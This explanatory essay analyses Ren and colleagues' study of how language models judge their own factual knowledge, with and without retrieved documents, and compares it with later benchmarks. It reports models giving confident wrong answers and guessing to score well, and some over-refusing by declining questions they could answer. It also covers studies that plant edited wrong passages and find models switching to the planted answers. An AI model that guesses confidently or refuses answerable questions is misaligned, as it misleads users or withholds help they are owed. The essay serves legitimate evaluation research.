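# Do language models know the limits of their factual knowledge? Ren et al.'s study of retrieval and self-assessment

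## What the study asked and how it measured self-knowledge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text and answer factual questions from what they retained. No model retains everything, and one that cannot tell which facts it lacks will give wrong answers as readily as right ones, in much the same tone. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly downloadable weights on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think". The models made more errors when the detail was missing, but they hedged those wrong answers about as often as their wrong answers to the complete questions.

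In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace this to incentives. Most tests give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so models tuned to do well on tests learn to guess. Models now differ considerably in how much they guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, even the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers only 68% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of just 4% on the benchmark, meaning that 4% of its responses that were not correct were wrong answers. But in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, two of the three frontier models in the comparison guessed on almost every question they could not answer.

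A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the factual questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Li, Zhao and colleagues judged existing definitions of the term inadequate in their survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, but this plain sense is enough to separate two kinds of progress. A developer can expand this boundary by getting more facts into the model, or can make the model better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most gains in factual accuracy have come from expanding the boundary.

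In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how well language models perceive the limits of their own knowledge, how retrieval augmentation affects the models, and how those effects depend on the kind of document a model receives. The team, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, posted a preprint in July 2023, revised it heavily in November 2024, and published the paper at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025.

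Retrieval augmentation means adding documents found by a search system to the prompt before the model answers. Ren and colleagues call these "supporting documents", whether or not they contain the answer. In closed-book answering, which the paper calls the "normal setting", the model has only what it learned in training.

Research on self-knowledge distinguishes calibration from discrimination because a model's confidence can be accurate on average but useless for judging individual answers. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is correct 60% of the time. This model is perfectly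 calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to distrust.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and withheld its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%, which discarded 52% of the valid answers. Declining a question that the model would have answered correctly is called over-refusal, and any measure of self-knowledge has to count it as well as confident mistakes.

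### One question, three prompts

Ren and colleagues asked each model to answer a question, to say whether it could answer, and to judge an answer, both with and without documents. They did not ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage. A simple example of a factual question is "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" (an illustration, not an item from the study).

The answering prompt asks for a short phrase that a program can compare with a reference answer, here "1869". It doesn't give the option to decline, so a model that has no idea when the canal opened should still produce a year. For the OpenAI models, the closed-book version tells the model to use its general knowledge to infer a response. The version with documents asks for "a speculative yet plausible and concise response" when the passages lack the exact information. The prompt for the two openly available models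 asks for a very short phrase and mentions neither speculating nor declining.

The next prompt asks for what the paper calls a priori judgement, the model's decision about whether it can answer the question, made before anyone scores an answer. It begins "Can you answer the following question based on your internal knowledge" and tells the model to give a short answer if it can and reply "Unknown" if it can't. When the prompt includes documents, the wording becomes "based on the given information or your internal knowledge". This wording is reasonable but asks a slightly different question, because a model that replies "1869" after reading a passage about the canal has shown that it can use the passage, but may have known nothing about the canal beforehand.

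For the posteriori judgement, the model receives the question and an answer, such as "1859", and must reply "True", "False" or, if it cannot judge, "Unknown". The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own.

The study's code repository, RUCAIBox's *LLM-Knowledge-Boundary*, runs the three prompts separately. In the example command for posteriori judgement in its instructions, the program loads answers that the model gave without documents and has the model judge them with documents from a keyword search. In a run of that kind, the model checks an old answer against new text, which is closer to grading someone else's answer than to doubting one it has just given. The command is only an example and does not establish which answers were used for each row of the published tables.

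Researchers still typically measure self-knowledge by asking models for their confidence before and after they answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two methods in newer models and reports that confidence stated after solving a problem is usually a better predictor of whether the answer is right. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance when stated beforehand, but distinguished them well when stated afterwards. Asking afterwards brought modest gains for factual recall, which is what Ren and colleagues tested.

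### What the measures count

An invented run of ten questions shows how the study turns these replies into numbers.

| Questions | Answer when told to answer | Reply when asked "Can you answer?" | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Right | Gives an answer | True |
| 4 | Right | Unknown | True |
| 5–8 | Wrong | Gives an answer | True |
| 9–10 | Wrong | Unknown | False |

The study's seven measures then come out as follows.

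| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | Answers that are the same string as a reference answer | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| F1 | Average word overlap between answer and reference | 48% |
| Give-up rate | Questions on which the model says it cannot answer | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Right/G | Correct answers among the questions it gave up on | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Right/¬G | Correct answers among the questions it did not give up on | 3 of 7, or 43% |
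| Eval-Right | Answers the model calls correct | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Eval-Acc | Verdicts that agree with the facts | 6 of 10, or 60% |

Exact match is harsh, so F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. If the model answers question 5 with "President Abraham Lincoln" and the reference is "Abraham Lincoln", exact match scores the answer 0. Two of the model's three words appear in the reference (a precision of 2/3), and both of the reference's words appear in the answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.8. With four exact matches and no shared words in the other five answers, the average F1 over the ten questions is 0.48. Exact match can also distort the measure of self-assessment, because a model that calls "President Abraham Lincoln" correct looks overconfident even though most human markers would agree with it.

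A model that outputs "Unknown" has given no answer to score, so Right/G uses its answer from the other run, in which the prompt required an answer. This exposes over-refusal, as on question 4. Right/¬G also uses answers from that run, as the study's numbers confirm. In the preprint, ChatGPT without documents gave up on 66.29% of the HotpotQA questions, with a Right/G of 9.76% and a Right/¬G of 33.63%. Weighting those two scores by their shares of the questions gives 17.81%, the EM score in the same row.

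Neither Right/¬G nor Right/G means much alone. Right/¬G goes up whenever a model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at choosing which questions to decline. The gap between them is more informative. The gap is only 10 points in the example, so "Unknown" is a poor signal that the answer would have been wrong.

The same three numbers also yield a single score that the paper does not print, the share of questions on which the choice to answer or give up matched whether the model's answer was right. Call it judgement accuracy. With G for the give-up rate, the formula is:

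judgement accuracy = (1 − G) × Right/¬G + G × (1 − Right/G)

Judgement accuracy in the example is 50%, because the model rightly attempted three of the ten questions and rightly declined two. A model that replied "Unknown" to every question would have scored 60%, because six of the ten answers in the example were wrong. A model can therefore get a high judgement accuracy on hard questions by declining them all, so the score needs to be read alongside EM.

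Eval-Right can match EM even when the model misjudges most of its answers. In the example, the model is overconfident because it calls 80% of its answers correct when only 40% are. If it had instead called four of the ten answers correct, and all four were wrong, Eval-Right would have equalled EM but Eval-Acc would have been only 20%. Agreement between Eval-Right and EM therefore shows only a crude calibration, on average, while Eval-Acc is the share of individual judgements that are right.

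The study's measures depend on a program that classifies replies by searching for set phrases. Ren and colleagues capped replies at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The program counted "unknown" or "no answer" as giving up, "true" or "correct" as approval, and "false" or "incorrect" as rejection. It could miss a refusal worded differently.

### Questions, documents and models

The questions come from three public datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries that real people typed into Google, with answers from human annotators. TriviaQA contains trivia questions. HotpotQA questions are designed to require combining more than one fact, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The final version of the study samples 500 questions from each dataset. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% is about 4 points either way. Right/G and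 Right/¬G are calculated from only part of the sample, so they are less precise. If a model gives up on 100 questions, the margin on Right/G can reach 10 points.

For each question, the model received ten supporting documents from one of three sources or, in some runs, from a combination of them. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. RocketQAv2 is a dense retriever, a neural network trained to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers so that a question's numbers are close to those of the passages that answer it. Both searched the same copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. The third source was ChatGPT, which wrote about ten passages per question without searching, using only what it had already learned in training.

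The sources differ in how often their documents contain the answer. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the ten documents contained it.

| Source of documents | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 54.79% | 81.75% | 50.03% |
| Dense retriever (RocketQAv2) | 80.47% | 88.98% | 51.13% |
| ChatGPT's own passages | 59.14% | 87.72% | 38.21% |

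For about half or more of the HotpotQA questions, none of the ten documents provided contained the answer. In those cases, a model should sometimes ignore the documents and answer from its own knowledge, or say "Unknown" if it doesn't know the answer.

Ren and colleagues tested five models. Three came from OpenAI: text-davinci-003, a late member of the GPT-3 family; gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, called ChatGPT in the paper; and gpt-4-0125-preview. The other two, LLaMA-2-Chat-7B from Meta and Mistral-7B-Instruct from Mistral, are small models with public weights. All five are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model can do today, but the study's prompts and measures remain more useful.

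### Two versions, two sets of numbers

The July 2023 preprint and the final version of the study report different experiments, so their figures may seem to contradict each other. The preprint covered only text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, on larger sets of questions. Its priori prompt also set a different standard, with the wording "Are you sure to accurately answer" the question instead of the final version's "Can you answer" it.

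The difference is clearest in how often ChatGPT declined to answer. On Natural Questions without documents, its give-up rate was 32.05% in the preprint and 57.40% in the final version. The wording alone would suggest a higher rate in the preprint, since being sure of an answer is a stricter test than being able to give one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 25-point jump if the 500 questions are a fair draw from the larger set. The ChatGPT model had also changed, since the version in the final paper dates from January 2024, after the preprint. Because the model, prompt and sample all differ, these two rates can't show which change was responsible. They do show that a give-up rate applies to a particular model under a particular prompt, not to ChatGPT in general. Figures from here on come from the final version.

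## Self-assessment without documents: are the models overconfident?

In the abstract of the published paper, Ren and colleagues write that language models "possess unwavering confidence in their knowledge". GPT-4's closed-book results on Natural Questions seem to support this. When the prompt required an answer, GPT-4 matched a reference answer on 34.6% of the questions. Yet it replied "Unknown" to only 15.2% when asked whether it could answer, and it judged 90.2% of its own answers correct. ChatGPT was about as accurate (33.4%) and judged nearly as many of its answers correct (84.4%), but it replied "Unknown" to 57.4% of the questions, so its confidence before answering was hardly unwavering.

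### Before answering

The other published percentages show whether a model declined the right questions, which the give-up rate alone does not. ChatGPT gave up on 57.4% of 500 questions, or 287, and indicated that it could answer the other 213. It got 76 of the 287 right when it had to answer (Right/G, 26.48%) and 91 of the 213 (Right/¬G, 42.72%). The total, 167 of 500, matches the 33.4% in the EM column. The same arithmetic works for all five models.

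| Model | Said it could answer, and was right | Said it could answer, but was wrong | Gave up, but was right when made to answer | Gave up, and was wrong | Judgement accuracy | Score for always replying "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 166 | 258 | 7 | 69 | 47.0% | 65.4% |
| ChatGPT | 91 | 122 | 76 | 211 | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 116 | 238 | 20 | 126 | 48.4% | 72.8% |
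| LLaMA2 | 82 | 385 | 1 | 32 | 22.8% | 83.4% |
| Mistral | 28 | 123 | 28 | 321 | 69.8% | 88.8% |

A program that printed "Unknown" every time would beat every model here. In ChatGPT's place, it would lose credit for 91 questions and gain it for 122. Even on the questions they chose to attempt, the models were right less than half the time, so by this score an attempt was on average a bad bet. But the comparison is harsh, because such a program would be useless, and it hides some real self-knowledge. All five models were right more often on the questions they attempted than on those they declined. (For LLaMA2 the evidence is thin, since it declined only 33.)

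GPT-4 had a lower judgement accuracy than ChatGPT, but it was better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the 76 questions GPT-4 declined, it would have got 69 (91%) wrong, compared with 211 of 287 (74%) for ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored lower because it declined so few questions. A model can therefore score poorly either because it is too willing to answer overall or because it misjudges individual questions.

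Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, devised a measure of the second failure alone. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They estimate it from one run in which the model may refuse and another in which it must answer the questions it refused. A model that refuses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For the older models, the counts above give an index of about 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for ChatGPT.

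Telling a model to be more cautious mostly changes how willing it is to answer. Pan and colleagues tried four system prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across five models, the refusal rate varied about four times as much as the index, relative to their averages. They also point out that a model can refuse exactly as often as it would be wrong and still refuse many questions it would have answered correctly.

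On HotpotQA, ChatGPT indicated that it could answer 108 questions, giving up on the other 78.4%, and got 104 (20.8%) right when it had to answer every question. These totals are close because unjustified attempts and unnecessary refusals almost cancelled out. Many of the questions it indicated it could answer were not ones it got right. The preprint's larger HotpotQA run, in which ChatGPT gave up less often, gives a rough idea of the scale, as about two-thirds of the answers it attempted were wrong.

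A model's willingness to answer also depends heavily on the prompt. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) made the same four-way count on Natural Questions, but asked for an answer and a statement of certainty together. They also marked more generously, accepting any response that contained the reference answer. Judgement accuracy was 56.5% for ChatGPT and 58.8% for GPT-4. ChatGPT was certain but wrong on 37.9% of the questions, and uncertain but right on only 5.6%. GPT-4's figures were similar, although with the more generous marking its judgement accuracy beat the 51.0% it would have scored by always expressing uncertainty.

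Ni and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt warning the model that it would be punished for being certain and wrong. The share of questions on which LLaMA2 expressed uncertainty rose from 16.8% to 69.2%. Its confident errors fell from 54.9% of all questions to 17.9%, but the share it answered correctly while expressing uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 10.3%, and its accuracy dropped by seven points. ChatGPT changed much less, from 29.2% uncertain to 40.9%. Since one sentence can change a model's expressed certainty as much as it did LLaMA2's, it is hard to call that confidence unwavering.

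Some recent models tend to be too cautious. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests how up to date a model's financial knowledge is, includes multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol chose the right option 41.7% of the time when it had to pick one. When "I don't know" was also an option, the model chose it 87.4% of the time and answered 75.6% of the remaining questions correctly. It was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer, but its overall accuracy fell to 9.5%. Since each question has four options, some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but probably not all.

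Ren and colleagues measured give-up rates with a program that detected refusals by matching phrases. Any refusals it missed would make a model look more confident than it was, although it should miss few from models that follow instructions well.

Mistral's figures have a more serious problem. The November 2024 revision gives two closed-book rows for Mistral on Natural Questions, one in which it gave up on 69.8% of the questions and another in which it gave up on 49.8%. Both rows are consistent with 56 right answers out of 500, so a single mistyped digit doesn't explain the difference, and the rows may come from separate runs. The table above uses the higher rate. With the lower rate, Mistral's judgement accuracy could not exceed 61%. These figures are not reliable enough to rank Mistral against the other models.

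### After answering

The models differed much less once they had an answer to judge. GPT-4 approved 451 of its 500 answers, but only 173 of the 500 matched a reference. Even if it approved all 173, it also approved at least 278 answers that counted as wrong, or 85% of its errors. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT approved at least 77% of its errors and text-davinci-003 at least 63%. LLaMA2 did best, approving at least 50%.

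ChatGPT's two judgements also contradict each other. It gave up on 287 questions but approved 422 answers, so at least 209 of the approved answers were to questions it had said it could not answer. Part of the reason may be that accepting a plausible answer is easier than coming up with one. When the model judges its answer afterwards, it sees a specific name or date, with no hint that the answer is its own.

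Eval-Acc should show what share of these verdicts were right, but it appears not to count all of them. With 500 verdicts, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2. GPT-4's Eval-Acc of 38.87% is not, and 12 of the 15 closed-book values across the three datasets have the same problem. The most likely explanation is that Ren and colleagues left out verdicts that were neither "True" nor "False", including "Unknown". This makes little difference for GPT-4, which can have at most 49 missing verdicts, but LLaMA2 could have as many as 208. If those verdicts expressed real uncertainty, Eval-Acc excludes some of the behaviour the study set out to find.

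### Right answers that count as wrong

The results so far rely on exact match, which is an unreliable measure on Natural Questions. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers to 301 of its questions by hand, including answers from text-davinci-003, one of the models Ren and colleagues studied. With 64 worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format, text-davinci-003 scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement. Without examples, when it tended to write long answers, it scored 12.6% and 71.4%.

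Across the 12 systems tested, half of the correct answers that exact match rejected meant the same as the reference answer, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". Others were more or less specific, such as a year in place of a full date. In some cases the reference answer was wrong.

When exact match rejects a correct answer that the model approved, it makes the model seem overconfident. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people mark answers from three of the same model families on about 3,000 Natural Questions items. The resulting accuracy figures are far closer to the models' self-assessments than the exact-match scores are.

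| Model | Said it could answer | Called its own answer correct | Right by exact match | Right by human marking in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 70.8% | 72.8% | 27.2% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT | 42.6% | 84.4% | 33.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 90.2% | 34.6% | 78.8% |

The last column is based on different answers from the other columns. Wang and colleagues used earlier versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, let the models answer at length, and removed questions with faulty or changing answers. The length and the filtering probably raised the scores, so people would likely have accepted somewhat fewer of the short answers in Ren and colleagues' study. Still, the gaps between these scores and exact match are around 40 points, which is probably too large for these differences in method alone to explain.

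If the human figures are even roughly right, they completely change the conclusion about the models' confidence before answering. In these figures, the models are not generally overconfident, but they differ in how readily they decline to answer. GPT-4 indicated that it could answer 84.8% of the questions and could answer perhaps 79%, so it was only slightly overconfident. ChatGPT indicated that it could answer 42.6% and could answer perhaps 73%, so its main fault was refusing too often.

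The evidence for overconfidence after answering is stronger, although the gap between approval and accuracy shrinks from about 50 points to about 10. At 78.8% accuracy, GPT-4 would have made 106 errors in 500 answers and approved at least 57 of them. The evidence is weaker for text-davinci-003. Its approval rate was 7 points above its accuracy as Wang and colleagues marked it, but slightly below the 75.8% that Kamalloo and colleagues found with worked examples. Nobody marked Mistral's answers by hand, but it approved 78.2% of them. That rate would be justified only if Mistral were about as accurate as GPT-4, which is hard to believe of such a small model.

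TriviaQA is a cleaner check because exact wording matters less there. In the preprint, ChatGPT scored 74.77% on it by exact match and approved 92.58% of its answers, a gap of 18 points, compared with 56 on Natural Questions in the same experiment. Human markers accepted 84.45% of ChatGPT's TriviaQA answers in a test by Wang and colleagues, run within about two months of the preprint's experiments. By that measure, ChatGPT was about 8 points overconfident and text-davinci-003 was 9 or 10. On the other hand, ChatGPT gave up on 12% of the TriviaQA questions in the preprint, and when it had to answer those, it got 44% right, even by exact match.

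## What retrieved documents change: accuracy, self-assessment and reliance on the text

Ren and colleagues conclude that supporting documents improve both a model's answers and its awareness of what it knows. On Natural Questions, ten passages from the dense retriever raised GPT-4's exact-match score from 34.6% to 43.6% and doubled LLaMA2's from 16.6% to 33.4%. On TriviaQA, however, dense retrieval lowered the score from 75.8% to 69.0% for GPT-4 and from 69.0% to 66.2% for ChatGPT.

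To find out why, Ren and colleagues read through TriviaQA questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly until it received documents. In many cases, ChatGPT had picked a wrong answer from the passages, and they suspect that a prompt with several passages is noisy. Starting accuracy probably matters too. GPT-4 already got three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions right, so documents could correct its answers on only a quarter of them and could introduce errors on the rest.

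Part of the gain on Natural Questions may come from wording. The dataset's reference answers are phrases that annotators marked in Wikipedia pages, so a model that copies a phrase from a Wikipedia passage is more likely to match one exactly. GPT-4's nine-point rise could therefore include questions it had already answered correctly, but in words that exact match rejected. Ren and colleagues argue instead that, because the models had already seen Wikipedia in training, any benefit from Wikipedia passages means that models fail to use knowledge they possess. But a model may have seen a fact and not retained it, or may have known it and phrased it differently.

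Accuracy kept rising as the number of passages went from 1 to 20, although each addition helped less. This happened even when every passage contained the answer, so the extra passages did more than raise the chance of including it. Of the LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the smallest gained the most, presumably because it had the least factual knowledge.

Search still makes current models much more accurate at checking claims. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which tested seven search-augmented setups, turning search on raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

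### Does retrieval improve self-assessment?

The best evidence that retrieved documents improve self-assessment is that the gap between Right/¬G and Right/G widened for all five models on Natural Questions. ChatGPT's gap grew from 16.2 to 29.1 points, but GPT-4's grew only from 29.9 to 31.7. GPT-4 gave up on so few questions that a change of 1.8 points is well within sampling error. ChatGPT's change is harder to dismiss, and the gap also widened in the preprint's larger run, from 24.0 to 33.8 points for ChatGPT and from 17.6 to 30.7 for text-davinci-003.

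Judgement accuracy, which also depends on how often a model chooses to answer, moved in both directions.

| Model | Without documents | With dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| LLaMA2 | 22.8% | 48.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| ChatGPT | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 69.8% | 58.0% |

Mistral's fall is doubtful. The other of its two conflicting closed-book rows gives 54.6%, which would turn the fall into a small rise.

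GPT-4's figure shows where an improvement can come from. With documents it gave up on 12.6% of the questions. It was right on 47.60% of those it attempted and, when made to answer, on 15.87% of those it declined:

judgement accuracy = 0.874 × 47.60% + 0.126 × (100% − 15.87%) = 52.2%

With retrieved documents, GPT-4 attempted 437 questions, up from 424, and got 208 right, up from 166. It rightly declined fewer questions, 53 instead of 69, so its score rose only because its answers improved. Even so, replying "Unknown" to every question would have scored 56.4%. LLaMA2 improved at both answering and declining, as its accuracy doubled and it declined at least 74 questions, up from 33.

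A model can get better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones and still lose judgement accuracy if it also gives up much less often. ChatGPT's give-up rate on Natural Questions fell from 57.4% to below 40%, and many of the extra attempts were wrong. The preprint has a starker case, in which text-davinci-003 received passages written by ChatGPT. Its gap on HotpotQA widened from 12.9 to 23.2 points, but its give-up rate fell from 35.8% to 8.6% and only 27% of its attempts were right. Its judgement accuracy dropped from 46.4% to 33.4%.

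Passages that ChatGPT had written itself had an even stronger effect. In the preprint, it gave up on 66.3% of HotpotQA questions without documents, but on only 12.8% with these passages. Its EM rose by less than seven points, while its judgement accuracy fell from 71.2% to 36.0%. The passages added no outside information, and for most questions none of them contained the answer. Much of the added confidence seems to have come simply from having relevant text in the prompt.

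Judgements made after answering improved more, at least on paper. On Natural Questions, text-davinci-003's Eval-Acc rose from 45.01% to 71.43%. How good that is depends on whether the model was judging its closed-book answers, as in RUCAIBox's example command, or new ones given with documents. In the preprint, 26% of text-davinci-003's closed-book answers were right, compared with 41% of its answers with documents. Calling every answer false would therefore score about 74% on the first set and 59% on the second. The model's own score in that experiment, 69.7%, beats only the second. (The comparison is rough, because Eval-Acc appears to leave out some verdicts.)

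LLaMA2's result deserves even more caution. Its Eval-Acc with documents was 73.08%, but it judged only 26 of its 500 answers correct. The smallest counts that give 73.08% are 19 out of 26 and 38 out of 52, so the figure may be based on only a few dozen usable judgments. Ren and colleagues also report that the smallest LLaMA2 model gained the most in Eval-Acc, and that finding would have the same weakness.

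### When the documents are wrong

Ordinary search results mix good and bad passages. To separate their effects, Ren and colleagues tested the models on Natural Questions with ten passages of one quality at a time. "Golden" passages came from the top 100 search results and contained a reference answer. "Highly related" passages ranked high but did not contain the answer. "Weakly related" passages were picked at random from the remaining top 100 results without the answer, and "random" passages came from anywhere in Wikipedia.

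The table combines GPT-4's accuracy in the final version with the preprint's figures for the two older models.

| Passages | GPT-4, EM | text-davinci-003, EM | text-davinci-003, give-up rate | ChatGPT, EM | ChatGPT, give-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Golden | 53.6% | 52.4% | 15.0% | 45.9% | 24.4% |
| Highly related, wrong | 21.6% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 47.1% |
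| Weakly related, wrong | 24.4% | 13.0% | 40.4% | 9.4% | 66.4% |
| Random | 34.4% | 23.9% | 87.9% | 12.7% | 91.0% |

For GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, passages close to the topic hurt performance far more than unrelated ones. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a related pattern in newer models. They told each model to decline if a passage lacked the answer, then measured how likely it was to answer anyway. Models were most likely to answer when given the irrelevant passages that search systems ranked highest. Although stronger search systems find the right passage more often, their irrelevant passages were more distracting than those from weaker systems.

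Ren and colleagues' figures probably overstate the damage somewhat. They sorted passages by whether the text contained a reference answer, and marked the models' answers against the same references. A passage that worded the right answer differently would be classed as lacking it, and a model that copied that wording would be marked wrong. Amiraz and colleagues guarded against this by using a separate model to remove passages that implied the correct answer without stating it in the expected words.

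Highly related wrong passages also undermined GPT-4's self-assessment. It gave up on 196 questions, of which it would have got 48 right (Right/G, 24.49%), and attempted the other 304, of which it got 60 right (Right/¬G, 19.74%). The higher accuracy on the questions it gave up on could be chance, since the difference is small, but there is no sign that its choice to answer predicted whether it would be right. In the preprint, text-davinci-003 did worse still. It gave up less often with these passages than with none, although its accuracy had more than halved. It attempted and got wrong at least 68% of all the questions.

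With random passages, GPT-4 instead gave up too often. It declined to answer 71.4% of the questions, compared with 15.2% when it had no documents, yet its accuracy when it had to answer hardly changed. The prompt explicitly allowed it to use its internal knowledge, which was evidently still available. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, likewise found that models given only irrelevant documents refuse questions they could have answered.

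These results change how to interpret the wider gap between Right/¬G and Right/G. When only some questions come with useful passages, a model can sort the questions quite well by checking whether the text seems to contain an answer. That is useful, but it assesses the passages rather than the model's own knowledge. If retrieval had made GPT-4 better at judging its own knowledge, ten irrelevant passages should not have led it to give up on so many questions it could otherwise answer.

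### Memory against text

Ren and colleagues also conclude that models rely heavily on the documents they receive and handle conflicts between documents and memory poorly. GPT-4's results show this reliance. It matched a reference answer on 173 questions without documents and on 108 with highly related wrong documents, so it lost at least 65 (38%) of the answers it had got right.

Whether this counts as handling the conflict poorly depends partly on the instructions. The OpenAI models are instructed to use their own knowledge if the passages contain no direct answer. A misleading passage often seems to contain one, so a model that repeats it is roughly following its instructions.

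Later experiments show how much such instructions matter. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that each model had answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer. One prompt told the model to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let it override them. The table gives the share of TriviaQA questions on which the model switched to the planted answer, averaged over three positions of the answer in the text.

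| Model | Told to trust the documents | Allowed to override them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 26% |

The newer models resisted planted answers much better than Mistral-7B did, but they sometimes replaced a correct answer with a planted one even when they were allowed to disagree.

Other set-ups give very different rates. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each question, with no instruction about which source to prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed it about 99% and 98% of the time. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71% across five models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model relied on memory by 80 percentage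 points or more. Ren and colleagues used only one prompt, so their result can't establish how readily GPT-4 follows documents in general.

There is no single right way to settle conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, showed GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 still drew on its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell by about 31 points when the passage made an implausible claim.

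Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put the problem in mathematical form. Suppose a system follows a fixed rule, such as always trusting the documents, and a share π of its documents are right. Its expected score is

S(π) = π × S(right) + (1 − π) × S(wrong)

where S(right) and S(wrong) are its scores with right and wrong documents. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well with good documents and badly with bad ones wins only when π is high enough. GPT-4's scores give a rough break-even point. With golden passages it scored 53.6% and with highly related wrong ones 21.6%, so S(π) passes its closed-book score of 34.6% when π is about 0.41. Real search results are less tidy, because the ten passages for one question usually include both kinds. Still, the calculation shows why the same reliance on documents can be sensible with one search engine and harmful with another.

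Pham and Tran's experiments also suggest that a model given a misleading document still has the correct knowledge but often fails to use it. They took questions that the models could answer unaided and supplied a wrong set of facts. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. When the models first wrote notes on their own knowledge of those facts, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. Part of the poor handling that Ren and colleagues observed may therefore come from asking for a short answer straight after the passages, without first having the model recall its own knowledge.

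### Letting the model choose

If a model could identify which questions it needs help with, a system could search only for those. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) points out that searching every time is slow and expensive and adds noise. Searching too rarely, however, leaves the model to answer fluently without the knowledge it needs. Using the dense retriever, Ren and colleagues tested two simple rules for when to give ChatGPT documents and compared them with always doing so.

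Under the first rule, ChatGPT judged whether it could answer before seeing any documents. If it replied "Unknown", it received them; otherwise it answered from memory. This did worse than always supplying documents, probably because ChatGPT attempted many questions and got them wrong. On Natural Questions it got 122 attempted questions wrong, and this rule would not have supplied documents for any of them.

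The second rule had ChatGPT make the judgement after reading the documents. If it replied "Unknown", it answered again without them; otherwise it used them. This did better than always supplying documents. In the preprint, when ChatGPT replied "Unknown" after reading the dense retriever's passages, its answers from those passages were right only 11% of the time, so answering from memory instead risked few correct answers.

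Ren and colleagues take the second result as further evidence that retrieval makes a model more aware of its limits. But the rule would work just as well if ChatGPT were only recognizing unhelpful passages. The rule also doesn't reduce the number of searches, because the system has to retrieve documents for every question before ChatGPT can judge them.

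## How the findings fit with calibration research and later tests

A model that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 99% sure will both reply "True" when Ren and colleagues ask for a verdict. This can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is 80% sure of each answer and gets 80% of them right, it should call every answer true, since each is more likely right than wrong. It would then approve 100% of its answers, though only 80% are right.

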